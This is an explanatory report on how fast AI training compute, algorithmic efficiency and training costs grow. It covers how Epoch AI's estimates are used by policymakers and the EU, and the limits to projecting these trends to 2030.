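In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) could trace only a small part of the factor of 22,000 to specific algorithmic changes. They trained small Transformers, replaced individual improvements with older methods, and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including the move from older designs to the Transformer, saved a factor of 7.9, well below the 21.7 expected from multiplying the separate gains. Published estimates for changes they couldn't test brought the total to about 76.

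They then trained models of different sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an earlier design that reads text one token at a time, grew with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. If the trend continued up to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, the advantage would be 352-fold. A better balance between model size and data, known as Chinchilla scaling, multiplies this by 3.7, and everything else multiplies it by 2.6, for a total gain of about 3,360-fold. That equals 2.1x per year, compared with Epoch's 2.8x. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the total gain depends on large amounts of compute.

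If this is right, a single invention can look like years of steady progress. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes this as mistaking one algorithm's growing advantage for a series of new algorithms. The growth rate then depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of Transformers with a "mixture of experts", which use only part of the network for each token. Their efficiency appears to rise 63% a year compared with LSTMs as developers add compute, but they are a constant two times as efficient as ordinary Transformers, which is a growth rate of zero. Scale dependence also undermines the attempt to divide the credit between algorithms and scale, because most of the Transformer's advantage requires both.

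However, the experiments were very small. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the 2023 comparison is at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, five orders of magnitude higher. When Epoch AI's newsletter discussed the paper in February 2026, the extrapolation went up to 10²³ FLOP and gave a total of more than 20,000. The later total of 3,360 shows how much the result depends on the endpoint of the extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might close some of the gap.

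*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but suggests another cause. Researchers may have developed algorithms suited to large scale because they expected more compute. If so, the historical pattern wouldn't show that progress must stop when compute stops growing, since researchers might look for other kinds of improvement.

Ho thinks better data explains much of the rest. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, and progress of 10x a year would make the newer model about a million times more efficient, which seems far too much for design changes alone. Developers now filter their data heavily and train on text from stronger models. DistilBERT, an early example of learning from another model, kept 97% of the original's ability with 3% of the training compute, but this overstates its efficiency because the 3% excludes the compute used to train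 the original. In Ho's view, data quality would also explain why models had kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, so they didn't test this explanation. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* now includes data quality and training techniques in its definition.

The broader definition allows much higher estimates. Ho's best guess, which includes post-training (the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or reason), is 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* analyzes how quickly the minimum compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Its 60x is a weighted average over several capability levels, and such averages are fragile. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth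 of the compute. Extrapolating from that pair alone would imply progress of more than 200 million times a year.

| Estimate | What it covers | Compute savings per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* | Algorithms, with data and model size fixed | 1.6x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Selected improvements, 2012–2023 | 2.1x |
| Ho and colleagues | Main training stage of language models, 2012–2023 | About 3x |
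| Ho's guess in the Epoch AI newsletter | All training, including post-training | 10x |
| MIRI | Catching up with an existing capability | 60x |

Some other estimates are close to Epoch's. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists the eight-month halving time alongside a guess of about 4x a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and a figure of about 3x from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025). The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 3x figure comes from the falling price of running models, adjusted for cheaper hardware, and running a model can become cheaper without training becoming more efficient.

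### Cost

In June 2024 Epoch AI reported that the cost of training frontier models had grown 2x to 3x per year for eight years. Cottier and Rahman (2024), in *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months*, gave a rate equal to 2.8x per year, near the top of that range. The November 2026 dashboard gives 3.5x per year, a doubling about every 6.6 months, but Epoch AI doesn't explain the increase or state which models and years the new figure covers. Over five years, costs would rise about twice as much at 3.5x per year as at 3x.

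The higher figure for cost growth may reflect the switch to language models, with no acceleration in spending. The yearly growth in a training run's cost equals the growth in its compute divided by the growth in compute per dollar. Training compute for frontier language models grows 5x per year and compute per dollar grows by 43% to 49%, so costs should grow by 3.4x to 3.5x per year. The older compute growth rate of 4.2x per year, for frontier models of all kinds after 2018, would give 2.8x to 2.9x.

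Epoch AI estimates that spending on compute is growing 4x per year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. Those totals aren't limited to individual training runs, so company accounts don't show how fast the cost of a training run is growing.

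## How were the growth rates used, and how far can they be projected?

Epoch's growth rates appear in an international scientific assessment, Stanford's annual survey of AI, European Union documents and at least one textbook. Some cite a growth rate as background, while others project it to 2030, which makes small errors in the rate much larger.

### Who used the figures

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment for policymakers, uses the growth rate of 5x per year. One chapter projects that by 2030 developers could train the largest models with about 3,000 times as much compute as today, but its summary gives 125-fold. Growth of 5x per year multiplies compute by 125 in three years and by 3,125 in five, so the two figures probably cover different periods. A technical supplement in the same chapter gives a third projection, based on existing growth rates, of 10,000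 times GPT-4's compute by 2030. Counting from Grok 4, the 125-fold projection comes to about 3,000 times GPT-4's compute and the 3,000-fold projection to about 70,000 times.

Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2025), a chapter of its AI Index, reported that the training compute of notable models doubled about every five months. Stanford HAI (2025) repeated the figure in a summary for policymakers. Doubling every five months means growth of 5.3x per year, which was Epoch's 2024 rate for the ten largest models. Epoch's rate for notable models was 4.1x. The difference may just be rounding, since Epoch's later fit for notable models gives a doubling time of 5.4 months, which rounds to five.

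The next edition, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), uses Epoch's estimate of 3.3x per year for growth in global computing capacity. The 2023 sales boom and gaps in the data probably raised that estimate, and a footnote mentions the uneven coverage. But the chapter's overview applies the 3.3x to "the computing power behind these models", which readers could easily mistake for training compute.

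In the EU, the AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for identifying general-purpose models that may pose "systemic risk". The European Commission cites Epoch for its estimate that training such a model costs tens of millions of euros. Epoch's Jaime Sevilla also helped write *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study of the threshold for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. Erben and colleagues proposed regular reviews so that the threshold could change over time. The European Commission (2025) says the project that produced this study informed its guidelines for model providers.

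These uses show Epoch's influence, but they don't independently confirm its numbers, because they rely on Epoch's own data and staff.

Old figures can also stay in use after Epoch revises them. In September 2025, CeSIA's *Forecasting*, part of an online textbook from the French AI safety centre, still projected that AI training would exhaust professionally edited text in 2024 and all text on the internet in 2040. More than a year earlier, Epoch had replaced those dates with a range of 2026 to 2032, which Stanford HAI's 2026 chapter uses. The textbook does warn that the projections unrealistically assume no major innovations in how efficiently models use data.

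The same page gives the cost of large-scale training runs as growing 1.6x per year, while Epoch's June 2024 dashboard gave 2x to 3x for frontier models. The *International AI Safety Report* puts the computing cost of current frontier runs at about $500 million. At 1.6x per year, the cost would reach 1% of US GDP, or roughly $330 billion, in about 14 years. At the current dashboard's 3.5x, it would take about five years.

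### How small differences compound

Epoch's 90% interval includes growth rates of both 4x and 5x per year. Over five years, the first multiplies compute by 1,024 and the second by 3,125, about three times as much.

Predicting when compute will reach a certain level is safer than predicting its level in a given year, because the date is less sensitive to the growth rate. A thousandfold increase takes 5.0 years at 4x per year and 4.3 years at 5x, a difference of about eight months.

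Predicting how many models will pass a fixed compute threshold requires more assumptions. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) first projects the size of the largest training run from hardware spending, chip performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then estimates how many notable models developers will release each year, and how much less compute each will use than the largest run, based on the pattern since 2010. In the median scenario, the largest run's compute grows by 4.6x per year.

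| Scenario | Largest training cluster in 2030 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | About 80 | 528 |

The scenarios rely partly on judgement. An early version implied so much demand for electricity that Epoch AI lowered the 2030 cost of the largest cluster by a third in the median scenario and by half in the aggressive one.

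The number of models known to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP is far below the median projection of 10 by the start of 2026 and about 30 a year later. Epoch AI published a list in mid-2025 with 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP but only two above 10²⁶, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 was speculative. Grok 4, released that July, brings the known total to three.

The shortfall may reflect limited disclosure more than a lack of large training runs. The list has no compute figure for several leading models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its estimate for GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is based on benchmark scores, a method that Epoch AI found to be off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size could move GPT-4.5 above the threshold. Because the projection covers only models whose compute Epoch can estimate, greater secrecy lowers the count even if developers train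 as many large models as expected.

One assumption that is easier to check is the median scenario's 18% annual growth in the number of notable models with known compute. Stanford HAI counted 95 notable models of all kinds in 2025, down from 98 in 2024 and 119 in 2023. Some recent models may still qualify once they have enough citations or users, but so far the count has not grown.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* separately forecasts 103 to 306 models above the EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Reaching that range from Epoch's count of 33 in mid-2025 would take growth of roughly 40% to 90% per year. If chip performance per dollar keeps rising by 49% per year, the cost of 10²⁵ FLOP will fall by about a third annually, so the Commission's cost estimate will become outdated too. The Commission has the power to change the threshold, and experts and EU governments have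 urged it to do so. As of April 2026, it had not committed to an update, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

### The limit on longer training runs

Whether training compute can keep growing at 5x per year depends on what has driven the growth. Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth since 2018. Using more chips accounts for about 40%, or 48% when Epoch AI counted only the five largest models at each point.

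Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, also found that longer training runs contributed to the growth in compute. The performance of the largest company-owned AI supercomputers grew by 3.0x per year between 2019 and 2025, while training compute for the largest models grew by 4.2x per year. Training runs lengthened by 1.4x per year, which accounts for the difference (3.0 × 1.4 = 4.2).

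Longer runs eventually stop being worthwhile. A developer who wants the best possible model by a certain date can start early and train for longer, or wait for better chips and algorithms. Suppose these improve at a combined continuous rate g, and a run keeps the chips and methods it started with. The benefit of a run lasting d years is then proportional to:

d × e^(−g × d)

The first term is the gain from training for longer, and the second is the loss from starting with older technology. The product is highest when d = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve by 3x per year and hardware by 1.35x, so g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40. The best training run length is therefore about 0.71 years, which matches Epoch's published estimate of 8.6 months.

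If training runs for frontier language models keep getting 1.4x longer each year, they would reach the maximum useful length around May 2027. The 90% interval runs from August 2025 to September 2029, partly because that maximum could be anywhere from 6 to 14 months. The maximum also depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is disputed. It would be under five months with Ho's guess of 10x per year, and almost a year with the 2.1x from Gundlach and colleagues.

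If training runs stopped getting longer and no other source of growth made up the difference, growth in training compute would fall from 5x per year to about 3.6x. Over five years, compute would then increase about 580-fold instead of 3,125-fold.

Epoch AI points out that developers could make up the difference by building data centres faster or by training one model across several sites. Developers have also had some spare capacity. Pilz and colleagues found that the largest company supercomputers had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs needed.

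If past trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 will need 9 gigawatts of power, more than any existing industrial facility uses. Pilz and colleagues expect power to be the main constraint, and suggest that companies may get around it by spreading training over several locations.

Their projected supercomputer also gives a rough test of the forecasts for 2030. Its peak speed would be 2 × 10²² FLOP/s. In nine months at 40% utilisation, it would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 380 times Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. That is more than enough for the 125-fold increase in the *International AI Safety Report*. The 3,000-fold increase would need about eight such machines, or four if developers used a number format that doubled the machines' speed.

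### The supply of chips

Spreading training across more sites doesn't remove the limit on the total number of chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* puts growth in the computing power used for frontier training at about 2.4x per year, close to the 2.3x growth in the stock of Nvidia chips. Training can grow faster than the chip supply only by taking a larger share of it, and that share can't exceed 100%.

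For now, frontier labs have room to expand their share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, including compute for experiments and for serving customers. If their share is 20% and their compute grows 4x per year while the world's grows 3x, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. If world capacity instead grows 2.6x per year, the rate Epoch later reported, they would use all of it in less than four years.

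After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's. To maintain 4x growth, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. A slowdown wouldn't stop progress, because even constant spending would add chips for years, and the chips would keep improving.

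### Is training compute still a good guide?

Even an accurate projection of training compute would be less useful if compute no longer tracked what models can do. Reasoning models have weakened that link. They learn partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a problem many times and training favours the successful attempts. They also use extra computation each time they answer.

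The *International AI Safety Report* gives GPT-5 as an example. OpenAI probably trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, but it did better on several benchmarks, including a set of PhD-level science questions. Reasoning models can also perform better after training if users let them compute for longer, so the same amount of training compute can correspond to several levels of performance.

Stanford HAI argues that better data can also make up for size. It cites Olmo 3.1 Think, an open model that has almost 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4 and, according to the chapter, comparable results on several benchmarks. The evidence for this claim is weaker, since the chapter's chart of scores on a mathematics competition shows Olmo 3 at 78% and Grok 4 at 93%.

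Reinforcement learning also makes training compute harder to define. Much of the computation goes into generating attempts, which a count based only on gradient updates would leave out. Epoch's current figure for AlphaGo Zero, for example, apparently excludes the simulated games.

In its 2025 threshold study, Epoch AI said it was an open question how the growing amount of computation used to run models would affect training. It defended its projections by arguing that the trends had survived major changes in AI over 15 years, and that its method had worked fairly well on past data up to five years ahead. This reasonably defends forecasts of compute, but it doesn't answer the objection about ability, because training compute could stay on trend while becoming a worse guide to what models can do.

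Epoch AI has partly answered that objection by changing what it measures. It doesn't estimate the training compute of reasoning models from their benchmark scores, because the usual relationship between the two may not hold for these models. The dashboard now begins with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI finds that models without reasoning improve by 6 points per year on this index, and that the frontier has risen more than twice as fast since reasoning models appeared.

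Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* presents another measure, the total computing power available to each developer for research, training and serving users. OpenAI's total quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, close to the 4–5x trend in training compute. The total doesn't show how much computing power OpenAI used for any one model, but Epoch can estimate the total from the company's disclosed power capacity even when the company publishes nothing about a model's training.
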